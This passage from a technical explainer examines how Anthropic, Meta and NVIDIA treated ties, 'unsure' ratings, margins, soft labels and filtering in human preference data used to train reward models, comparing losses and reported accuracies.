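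A predicted probability of 50 percent means either that annotators with definite views would split evenly between the two responses, or that the reward model has not learned which one they would prefer. It can't mean that annotators told Anthropic the responses were about equal, because Anthropic left those comparisons out of the data.

### The public dataset

Anthropic published the comparisons as pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. The published data also seems to leave out the weakest preferences. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) lists 43,835 helpfulness and 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in the released training data from the first stage, and 22,007 from the last. These figures nearly match the sizes Bai and colleagues gave for their filtered data.

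The release also appears to omit how strong the remaining preferences were. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if Anthropic had included the annotators' ratings. They trained ten reward models on the data and used the average reward gap between the two responses in each pair as the strength of the preference. They published a version of the dataset with these estimates added.

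Their estimates suggest that the filter left many doubtful pairs in the dataset. In one, a user wants help setting up a running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap between them was 0.0027, yet for the pair to be in the dataset, an annotator must have clicked something stronger than the small letters. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded choice in 54.4 percent of pairs with an estimated strength near zero, which is close to chance, and in 95.6 percent of the 500 strongest pairs.

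These numbers can't show which button an annotator clicked, because the ten models learned from the same win-or-lose labels. The models may also have all missed an annotator's good reason for a choice. But researchers were still looking for ambiguous pairs in 2025, when *Two Minds Better Than One* sorted the dataset's comparisons into robust, non-robust and ambiguous ones.

Anthropic's choices affected many models besides its own. By late 2024, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work and developers had trained more than 200 models on the dataset. Meta used it for the reward models behind its Llama 2 assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. Meta's safety reward model trained on all of the harmlessness comparisons and on Meta's own data, for which annotators could answer "negligibly better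 / unsure". The model therefore learned from Anthropic's red-teaming pairs without the comparisons that Anthropic's annotators had found closest, and in many of those pairs the winner was only the less harmful of two harmful responses.

### Probabilities in place of votes

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried replacing the human harmlessness judgments altogether. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a language model a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The language model had to answer (A) or (B). The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer and turned the two into a soft label:

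target for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

If the language model gives (A) a probability of 0.3 and (B) a probability of 0.1, the target is 0.75. Training on that pair alone would move the gap between the two reward scores toward 1.1. A near-tie with a target of 0.52 stays in the data and brings the two scores closer together. The researchers produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons.

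Soft labels worked much better than rounding each target to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The paper does not include a corresponding test that turns the human annotators' eight-point ratings into soft labels.

The label could show degrees of uncertainty, but the language model still had only two answers to choose from. In the example above, the remaining 0.6 of probability is on other text, possibly including "neither", and the formula discards it. The researchers also drew one of 16 principles at random for each pair. If one principle favored A and another favored B, the label depended on which they had drawn, so a conflict between principles did not produce a target near 0.5.

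In another version, the language model reasoned step by step before answering. Its probabilities were then usually close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the target probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. With a target of 0.6, the ideal reward gap is only 0.41, so even the most confident label was treated as close to a tie. With human preferences, Anthropic had instead deleted the near-ties and counted every other preference as certain.

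People still judged the finished assistants. Anthropic told them that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded the question. Earlier annotators did not have this rule, and the researchers thought those annotators' choices had probably taught the older reward models to favor evasion.

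## How did Meta use "negligibly better / unsure" in Llama 2?

Meta kept the kind of doubtful comparison that Anthropic had discarded. To train Llama 2-Chat, the assistant it released in 2023, Meta had annotators choose the better of two responses and then rate how much better it was. The lowest rating was "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators had still chosen a response in the pairs with that rating, and Meta trained its reward models on them. A year later, for Llama 3, the company discarded such pairs.

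### A winner first, then a rating

An annotator wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model, which had different randomness settings so that the responses would vary. *Llama 2* explains that Meta preferred two-way comparisons to other schemes mainly because they brought in more varied prompts. After choosing, the annotator rated the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

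The last rating, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two different answers. Annotators could choose it because they found one response very slightly better, or because they couldn't decide which was better. Those who found the responses exactly equal, or did not want to rank them, would also have had to choose it, because the scale had no weaker option.

Annotators had to choose a response before they could say they were unsure. If an annotator who can't rank candor against gentleness in the dying-parent pair picks the gentle response and marks it "negligibly better / unsure", Meta's record is the same as for someone who thought the gentle response was negligibly better.

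Meta screened annotators partly for agreement with its own staff, which Anthropic had not done. In one test, candidates graded and ranked answers across 31 questions and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. A test like this probably keeps out careless people, but it is less informative about how those who pass will rate pairs that Meta's own team would disagree on.

### A margin of zero still names a winner

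Unlike Anthropic, Meta wanted its reward model to learn from preference strength, so it subtracted a margin, m, from the reward gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With a margin of 1, the chosen response has to score 1 point further ahead of the rejected one to reach the same loss as with no margin. Meta tried two sets of margins. The table shows both, along with how hard training on a pair pushes the two scores apart when the reward model scores the responses equally. This push is the slope of the loss, 1 − sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

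| Rating | Small margin | Push | Large margin | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A margin of zero turns the formula back into the standard loss, so an "unsure" pair still trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher. When the two responses have equal scores, the loss pushes the scores apart about two thirds as hard for an "unsure" pair as for a "significantly better" pair with the small margins, and a little over half as hard with the large ones. A soft label of 0.5 would give no push at equal scores.

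The difference in push between the ratings grows once the reward model scores the winner higher. When the winner is 3 points ahead, an "unsure" pair has a push of only 0.05, while a "significantly better" pair with the large margin still has 0.50. The difference shrinks when the reward model disagrees with the annotator. If the recorded winner is 2 points behind, the two pushes are 0.88 and 0.99. An arbitrary pick therefore changes the scores most when it contradicts what the reward model has learned from other comparisons. Over many similar pairs, arbitrary picks for opposite sides should largely cancel out.

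The margins made little difference to the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. On "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test set, accuracy was 79.1 percent without a margin, 80.4 percent with the small margins and 80.7 percent with the large ones. On "negligibly better / unsure" pairs it was 54.5, 55.0 and 54.3 percent, and overall it was 62.5, 63.0 and 62.9 percent.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches. If the helpfulness test set therefore had at most about 14,000 comparisons, half a percentage point is at most about 70 of them. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't specify which of the two sets of margins Meta used in the final reward models, but "unsure" pairs have a margin of zero in both. NVIDIA later tested the margin loss on its own data.

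Margins also split the scores into a high group and a low group, especially with the large margins, because they increase the ideal reward gap between responses. For example, suppose 80 percent of annotators would call response A significantly better, and the other 20 percent would call B significantly better. Under the standard loss, the ideal gap is 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 80 percent in the Bradley-Terry model. With a margin of 3, the ideal gap is about 4.1, which would correspond to 98 percent. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts in the scores and recommended more work on calibration.

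### How predictable were the doubtful winners?

The final reward models predicted annotators' choices much less accurately when the annotators had reported a weak preference. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and the table shows each model's accuracy on its own test set.

| Rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
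| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The 54.7 percent accuracy on "negligibly better / unsure" pairs is only slightly above the 50 percent that guessing would give. A rough calculation suggests how many of the annotators' picks reflected a real preference. If tiny preferences are as predictable as "slightly better" ones, at 60.9 percent, and unsure annotators picked at random, then about 43 percent of the picks reflected a real preference. Tiny preferences are probably harder to predict than slight ones, in which case the share would be higher.

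Both test sets must lean toward the weaker ratings, the safety set more so, because overall accuracy was lower than it would have been if annotators had used the four ratings equally often. Equal use would have given 66.0 percent for the helpfulness model and 72.9 percent for the safety model.

Meta's researchers attributed the low accuracy on close pairs to annotators' subjectivity and reliance on small details, and argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the assistant. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the "unsure" pairs belonged in the training data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the paper reports no version trained without the weakest ones. OpenAI had run a similar test on its summarization data, and keeping the weak answers generally helped.

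### More doubt as the models improved

Meta collected comparisons weekly and retrained the assistant along the way, so later annotators were judging better models. *Llama 2* reports that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose "dramatically" over the 14 batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, and the final three contain 45 percent of the 1,418,091 comparisons. Pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" were therefore most common in the batches that contributed the most data.

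Meta's explanation is that annotators found it hard to pick a winner from two equally good responses. This is plausible and fits the falling accuracy that Anthropic saw as its own models improved. But Meta had also told annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and the scores in its own analysis suggest that prompts did get harder on average over the same period. Someone comparing two long answers to a hard question may be unsure because they can't check either of them. More "unsure" ratings could therefore mean more near-ties, more annotators who couldn't judge the answers, or both. Separate labels for a tiny preference and for doubt would have helped to distinguish these causes.

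The paper's wording favors the first reading, because it describes pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" as samples with "similar responses". But the rating describes the annotator's preference, which can be weak even when the responses are very different. The candid and the gentle advice about the father's house have almost nothing in common, and an annotator could still be unsure which is better.

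When Meta compared finished models, it did offer a middle option, "about the same", at the center of a seven-point scale. Annotators used the scale to compare a response from Llama 2-Chat with one from a competitor. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36 percent of comparisons, tied 31.5 percent, and lost the remaining 32.5 percent. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed less when the models were evenly matched, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were.

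Nearly a third of the comparisons were ties, which shows that annotators often used a middle option when Meta gave them one. This share can't tell us how many training comparisons would have been ties, because those were between two versions of Meta's own model and used different prompts.

### When both responses are unsafe

For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and then chose the safest response according to Meta's guidelines. Anthropic's red-teamers had done the reverse. Meta also collected a safety label for each pair:

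| Safety label | Share of safety data | Accuracy of the safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, the other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Meta excluded the fourth combination, in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because its researchers believed that people would also prefer the safer response. Many of these choices were probably mistakes, since the task was to pick the safest response. Others may have come from annotators who thought the "safe" response was a pointless refusal, or who disagreed with the guidelines about what counts as unsafe. Meta doesn't report how many pairs it excluded, and the three percentages add up to 100 without them.

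In almost half of the data, annotators had to pick the safer of two safe responses. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs was only 56.9 percent, about what one would expect if annotators saw little difference in safety. They may have chosen the more useful response instead. Meta found that including 10 percent helpfulness comparisons in the safety model's training data especially improved accuracy on these pairs.

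In another third of the comparisons, both responses were unsafe. Suppose someone asks how to hide income from the tax authorities, and one response gives a complete scheme while the other gives a vague one. The vague response wins because it would do less damage. The standard loss captures which response is better, but not that both are bad.

Meta dealt with this by adding an auxiliary safety loss, which trained the reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. The reward model became much better at recognizing unsafe responses, with the share it scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 rising from 73.0 to 90.4 percent. But it became hardly any better at picking the less unsafe of two unsafe responses, where its accuracy rose from 59.5 to 59.9 percent.

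The first of these skills matters more for training the assistant. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This rule depends on how high a response scores, not just on whether it beat another one, so a response that won only because the alternative was worse could still get a low reward.

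The safety label therefore partly served as a "neither is valid" button. Annotators still had to pick a winner, but Meta also recorded when both responses had failed and used that information in training. Meta collected the label only for the safety data, so if both responses to an ordinary question were useless, a helpfulness annotator could only pick one and rate it "negligibly better / unsure".

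### Llama 3 drops the word and the pairs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta changed most of this procedure for its next generation of models. Annotators still chose between two responses and rated the choice on four levels, but the lowest level was now "marginally better", with no mention of "unsure". For training, Meta kept only the pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better", and discarded those with "similar responses". This filter was stricter than Anthropic's because it removed pairs rated at either of the two lower levels.

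In 2023, annotators could report that they were unsure, but Meta still trained on their choice. In 2024, they no longer had that option, but Meta would probably have left the pairs they were unsure about out of the reward model's training data. The 2024 approach is arguably fairer to someone who can't rank candor against gentleness, because a reluctant click on "marginally better" no longer counts in favor of either. It also means that an assistant gets no direct training from the cases annotators found closest.

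Meta applied the filter to the comparisons it used for both the reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the assistant directly on comparisons, making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. For Llama 3, DPO replaced the reinforcement learning Meta had used for Llama 2-Chat. Meta now used the reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, then trained the assistant to imitate the selected responses.

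Meta also removed the margin because its benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew. The margin would have had little effect after the filter anyway, since only the top two ratings remained. Without a margin, "better" and "significantly better" pairs both give a push of 0.50 at equal scores, the same as an "unsure" pair in Llama 2.

It isn't clear when the filtering began. The Llama 3 report says that, "following Llama 2", Meta used all its preference data after removing pairs with similar responses. But the Llama 2 paper mentions no such filter in its account of reward modeling, and it gives a margin for "unsure" pairs, which would have been pointless if Meta had deleted them. "Following Llama 2" may refer only to using all the data. The Llama 3 report also doesn't give the number of pairs Meta removed, which could be large if weak preferences kept becoming more common as the models improved.

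### Editing as a way out

Llama 3's annotators had one new way to express dissatisfaction with the response they chose, which was to improve it by rewriting it themselves or giving the model feedback for another try. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Anthropic's late experiment with editing had produced only pairs of responses.

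An annotator who thinks both responses are poor can use an edit to show what a good one would look like, and the reward model learns to score the edited response above the original winner. This provides more information than a "neither is valid" click, but it takes longer. Editing helps less when the annotator finds no fault with either response. Someone torn between a candid response and a gentle one could write a third that combines them, but that would be new advice and wouldn't show which of the first two was better.

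In conversations where the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two messages from the assistant and chose the better one or, if both had major problems, edited one instead of choosing. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message.

The data for Llama 3's image features are harder to interpret. Annotators rated pairs on a seven-point scale, and each pair ended up with a chosen and a rejected response. Meta doesn't give the scale's labels, but its seven-point scale for evaluating finished models had "about the same" in the middle. If the image scale did too, some pairs must have had no winner, and Meta doesn't explain what it would have done with them.

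In those evaluations, Meta counted a win only when annotators rated a response "better" or "much better", not "slightly better", and it left ties out of the published charts. By 2024, Meta was treating slight preferences much like ties in both training and testing.

### Later work at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, describes other kinds of signals. To improve the models behind social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta uses reward models that estimate engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product. Someone who keeps chatting adds to such a metric whether or not they could have said which of two responses was better.

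*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset that Meta released. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and ranked responses by their own "preferences, values, and interests" instead of following a rubric. This removes one reason for refusing to compare responses. An annotator who doesn't feel entitled to decide what an assistant should tell every grieving daughter could still say which answer they would want for themselves. But ranking by personal preference wouldn't help someone who sees no common measure for honesty and comfort.

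## Why did NVIDIA's HelpSteer project remove the tie option, and what replaced it?

NVIDIA left a tie option out of its comparisons because its researchers thought annotators would use it to avoid deciding. HelpSteer, its series of public datasets for training reward models, never had a tie option to remove. In the first two releases, annotators rated each response separately and could give two responses the same rating. When NVIDIA added comparisons in October 2024, annotators had to favor one response unless both were worthless. The latest dataset contains zeros that look like ties, but the researchers computed them from answers that favored opposite responses.

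### Ratings that could be equal

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) avoided comparisons in the original dataset. About 200 contractors from Scale AI rated one response at a time, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers chose ratings to reduce the workload, since each extra response to a prompt adds one response to rate but would have to be compared with all the others. With four responses per prompt, annotators had four responses to rate instead of six pairs to compare.

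Annotators can also use ratings to record that two responses are about equally helpful, by giving both a 3, or that both are useless, by giving both a 0. A forced choice doesn't let them record either. NVIDIA trained its reward models to predict the ratings, so the models could learn to give both responses low scores when both were bad.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of responses to two per prompt and raised the number of annotators rating each response from one to at least three. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. The annotators also compared the two responses, but in June 2024 NVIDIA published only the ratings. The researchers later explained that they had lacked the resources to test whether the comparisons were useful.

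### Seven answers and no zero

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the comparisons four months later. Annotators had chosen from seven answers, each with a numerical code. They could call Response 1 much better (−3), better (−2) or slightly better (−1), or call Response 2 slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The seventh answer was "Neither response is valid" (−100).

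The researchers left out an "equally good" answer to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at even minor differences. They cited Anthropic's and Meta's projects as their inspiration. Both companies had forced a choice, but annotators could use Anthropic's small letters or Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" for doubtful cases. NVIDIA's weakest answer was just "slightly better", and the researchers trained on it whenever the annotators they counted agreed on which response was better.

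### Ties go to the shorter response

NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to judge responses first by how well they followed instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" when the responses were similarly appropriate and the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. If they still considered the responses tied, they were to prefer the shorter one, and to use their own judgment only if both had the same length.

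*HelpSteer3-Preference* kept this rule in 2025, in guidelines that told annotators to "slightly prefer the shorter one". When two responses looked equal, annotators could also choose based on a typo or on how complex they liked the language to be.

Unless someone flagged the prompt, an annotator who couldn't choose in the dying-parent pair would therefore have had to mark the shorter answer "slightly better."

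The rule can also turn a tie into a unanimous preference. If three annotators all see a tie and follow the guidelines, all three record a slight preference for the shorter response, and the pair goes into training. If they see small differences but disagree about which response is better, the pair gets a zero and is left out of training.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many preferences came from this rule, and the codes don't show it. But its reward models did not favor short responses. The researchers tested a model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. It picked the better response 84.6 percent of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8 percent when the worse one was longer. If the rule pushed the model toward brevity, the effect was evidently too weak to outweigh whatever made it favor length.

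### One "neither" can remove a pair

Annotators could reject both responses only for what the guidelines called "egregious issues". In one example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

The code for "neither", −100, can't be averaged with the other answers. Answers of −100, 1 and 2 would average about −32, which would indicate an extreme preference for Response 1 even though two of the three people preferred Response 2. The researchers therefore had to remove "neither" answers before averaging, and the two papers describe this step differently.

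In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues appear to have removed individual "neither" answers and kept the rest of the sample. They write that fewer than 10 percent of samples had under three usable answers, because some annotators skipped the task or called both responses invalid. That explanation would make little sense if a single "neither" had removed the whole sample. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the researchers dropped every sample with at least one "neither".

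Suppose four annotators answer −100, 1, 2 and 2. If the researchers remove only the −100, the remaining answers average 1.67, which rounds to 2, and the pair enters training with Response 2 as the better one. Under the stricter rule, they discard the whole pair. One annotator's rejection then overrides the other three preferences, which is defensible if that annotator caught an error the others missed. But the rule also probably makes pairs with two very bad responses scarce in the data.

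The 2025 paper presents the stricter rule as "following" the earlier one. The procedure may have changed, or the earlier description may have been loose. The two papers don't report how often annotators chose "neither".

### How a zero comes about

After dealing with "neither", the researchers reduced each pair's answers to one number. They kept the three answers closest to one another, to limit the influence of outliers. They discarded the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. The top two rows of the table are examples from HelpSteer2-Preference, and the other two show the same steps applied to invented answers.

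| Annotators' answers | Closest three | Span | Average, rounded | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | not needed | Discarded for disagreement |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33, rounded to 0 | Left out of training |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Response 2 wins slightly |
| −2, −2, −2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2 | 0 | −2 | Response 1 wins |

A combined score of zero can only come from annotators who reported slight preferences in opposite directions. The scale has no 0, so −1 and 1 are 2 points apart, which is the most the filter allows. A −1 and a 2 are 3 points apart, so the filter won't keep both. Annotators who remain on opposite sides after filtering must therefore all have answered "slightly better".

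Some of those people may have seen no difference and picked a side, while others may have had a real but weak preference. The zero doesn't distinguish between these cases, although charts in both papers label it "A = B", and Wang and colleagues say the equals sign means that one response is "as good as" the other.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers excluded the 22 percent of samples where annotators' answers averaged close to zero, because such an average indicates low confidence and might add noise. That left 7,118 of 9,125 pairs. They had already discarded 10 percent of tasks because the annotators' three closest answers were too far apart.

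The bottom row of the table shows how a disagreement can disappear when the scale has no zero. Suppose three of five people judging the dying-parent pair call the candid response better, and two call the gentle one better. The three closest answers are identical, so the pair enters training as if everyone had preferred the candid response. If only three people had judged it and split two to one with the same strength, the researchers would have discarded it.

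The 2025 dataset includes the zeros, but its researchers did not use them for reward models. Others who download the data must decide how to handle them. For a zero, the loader in NVIDIA's training software, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response and logs a warning that "we don't know which response is better".

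When both sides of a pair contain the same text, the reward gap is always 0 and the loss is always 0.69. No change to the model can lower that loss, so the pair has no effect on training except to take up a place in the batch. A soft label of 0.5 on the two real responses, which OpenAI used for ties in 2017 and 2021, would instead pull their scores together.

### Did annotators find real differences?

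The best evidence for leaving out a tie is that annotators showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference for one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. The researchers took this as a sign that comparisons separate responses more finely than ratings do. They also cited a 2000 study of value surveys by McCarty and Shrum, in which forced rankings produced more differentiated answers than ratings did.

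But people who see no difference can also produce a consistent preference. If three annotators pick a side at random, they all agree a quarter of the time. Among five annotators, at least three always agree, and the filter keeps those three. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample, so if every sample had either three or five, about a fifth had five. Random picks would yield a consistent preference in about 40 percent of pairs, or somewhat fewer if the five-person samples were more likely to be discarded. Annotators who broke ties by length would agree even more often. The 45.5 percent probably includes some differences that people noticed, but it is weak evidence of how many.

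Another check is whether the order of the responses affected the choice. Annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5 percent of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8 percent. This gap accounts for most of the overall lean toward Response 2, which won 41.6 percent of tasks against 36.5 percent for Response 1. People with no real preference might favor whatever they read last. But the separate ratings leaned the same way by about as much, so Response 2 may have come from stronger models more often.

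In a few of the written justifications, annotators said the two responses were equal, even though they had just had to pick the better one.

### Higher agreement from fewer answers

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Their version squares the distance between two answers, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

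| HelpSteer2-Preference data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All the comparisons | 0.489 |
| Closest three answers, without the pairs that spanned too far | 0.843 |
| The same, without the zeros | 0.878 |

Kappa rose between the top row and the bottom one because the researchers removed annotators who disagreed with the rest, then pairs on which annotators disagreed. No annotator changed an answer. The researchers regarded the final figure as a sign of reliable data, and it does describe the pairs they trained on, but the top row is a better guide to how often annotators agreed. The published kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also describes filtered data.

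Agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings also rose, from 0.465 to 0.706 and then 0.791, but only part of the increase came from deleting data. Wang et al. and Scale AI clarified the guidelines on difficult cases during the work, such as how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. They also removed unreliable annotators, kept the three closest ratings, and finally dropped about 10 percent of samples. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

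The filtering seemed to help the reward model. NVIDIA tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. A model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when the researchers put the widely split pairs back, and to 92.3 when they also used every answer instead of the closest three.

This result differs from OpenAI's on summaries, where removing answers given with low reported confidence generally made the reward model worse. NVIDIA instead removed answers that conflicted with other annotators' answers. Both results can hold, since a hesitant answer may still be right more often than not. NVIDIA's tests don't show whether adding the zeros back with a soft label would help, because the tests didn't include them.

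### Two vendors, two patterns

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples in four parts. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general questions, science and code, and a company called Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, with results peaking near −2 and 2. In the multilingual part, the results peaked at zero.

The researchers offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, while Translated's annotators hedged more often. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared before April 2023, when people may have asked simpler questions because the models were weaker.

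Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's annotators also produced HelpSteer2-Preference, where the results peaked at zero. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their results have two separate peaks. Both causes may have contributed, or the responses may have differed in other ways. Having the two vendors judge some of the same pairs would help separate these possibilities.

The difference affects how much data a company keeps. Zeros come only from opposing slight preferences, so a vendor whose annotators often answer "slightly better" will tend to produce more zeros. A company that drops zeros would then lose more of that vendor's work, even if the annotators were just more candid about close calls.

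The multilingual data was still useful despite results near zero. A reward model trained on that part alone scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9 percent for one trained on the three English parts. On JudgeBench, the English model scored higher, with 73.7 percent against 69.4 percent. The parts differ in language, topic and size as well as in how strongly annotators expressed themselves, so these scores can't isolate the effect of hedging.

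### Giving slight preferences less weight

Wang and colleagues also tested how a reward model should use preference strength. They compared the standard loss with Meta's margin loss and a new version, the scaled loss. If m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", then

scaled loss = −m log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This has the same effect as training the reward model on a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The margin loss instead subtracts m inside the sigmoid. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when they start equal, along with the RewardBench results.

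| | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push for "slightly better" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Push for "better" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Push for "much better" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| RewardBench score, trained from scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench score, starting from a model trained on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

A slight preference affects training about three quarters as much as a strong one under the margin loss, but only one third as much under the scaled loss. The scaled loss suits a dataset in which annotators had to report ties as slight preferences, because an arbitrary winner does less damage. The researchers make a similar point about mistakes, which they expect to be more common when people see only a slight difference.

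The margin loss can also stay high when the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. If the model scores the winner 1 point higher and annotators called it much better, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The researchers thought that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. Meta had set its margin to zero for "negligibly better / unsure", but NVIDIA's smallest margin was 1, so the model was trained to give the winner a clear lead even when a tie had been broken by length.

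The advantage of the scaled loss is modest. The researchers report one score for each loss, without error bars, and used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. The 2025 paper stopped using RewardBench because top models already scored above 95 percent and formatting revealed the correct answer in some tasks. It still used the scaled loss but did not repeat the comparison.

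Ratings, which allow two responses to be equal, did about as well as forced comparisons. A reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 92.7 for one trained from scratch on comparisons with the scaled loss. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave 93.7. When the researchers replaced the real comparisons with ones calculated from differences in ratings, the score was only 92.9, so the real comparisons seem to have added information that the ratings lacked. But NVIDIA never collected comparisons with a tie option, so these results can't show whether leaving it out improved the data.

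### A judge that may not call a tie

NVIDIA has continued to use the data and a similar format in newer models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3 data, votes from Arena and synthetic safety examples. The model rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, then ranks the pair from 1 (Response 1 is much better) to 6 (Response 2 is much better). A 3 means that Response 1 is slightly better and a 4 means that Response 2 is, so no whole number stands for a tie.

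In the 2025 HelpSteer3 paper, the instructions for a model judging responses were stricter than those for people. Even if the model gave both responses the same helpfulness score, it had to "differentiate them strictly" in the ranking. It could not answer "neither", but it could rate both responses 1, as human annotators could in their separate ratings.

Nemotron 3 Nano learned from these scores. For each prompt it wrote 16 responses, and the reward model compared each one with the next in a circle. If two responses had the same helpfulness score, the ranking broke the tie:

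new score for Response 1 = old score + (3.5 − ranking)

new score for Response 2 = old score + (ranking − 3.5).

If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 3, the new scores are 4.5 and 3.5. Every tie becomes a gap of at least 1 point. A ranking of 1 would turn the same tie into 6.5 and 1.5, a wider gap than the helpfulness scale allows, although a model is unlikely to score two responses equally and then rank one much better.

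Each response came first in one of its two matches and second in the other, and NVIDIA averaged its scores from both. This limits the harm from arbitrary choices. If the reward model slightly favors whichever response comes first, a response that is as helpful as both its opponents gains half a point in one match and loses it in the other. In its account of the reward model's training, NVIDIA doesn't explain how it handled ties in the Arena votes, though a scale from 1 to 6 has no value for a tie.

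*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) reuses the same data mix and the same kind of reward model. NVIDIA had the reward model compare every pair of responses to a prompt, instead of comparing them in a circle, and combined the scores as it had for Nemotron 3 Nano.

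## What becomes of skipped tasks, flags and written comments?

Skipped and flagged tasks usually produce no comparison, so reward models aren't trained on them. Written comments are kept more often. OpenAI's researchers have used them to check judgments that looked wrong, and NVIDIA once trained models to write them. But both companies trained their ordinary reward models only on choices and ratings.

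### Unclear prompts that annotators ranked anyway

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to use the Skip button in InstructGPT's labeling interface only for very unclear tasks, and otherwise to do their best to work out what the user wanted. They don't report how often annotators skipped tasks or whether anyone else saw the skipped prompts.

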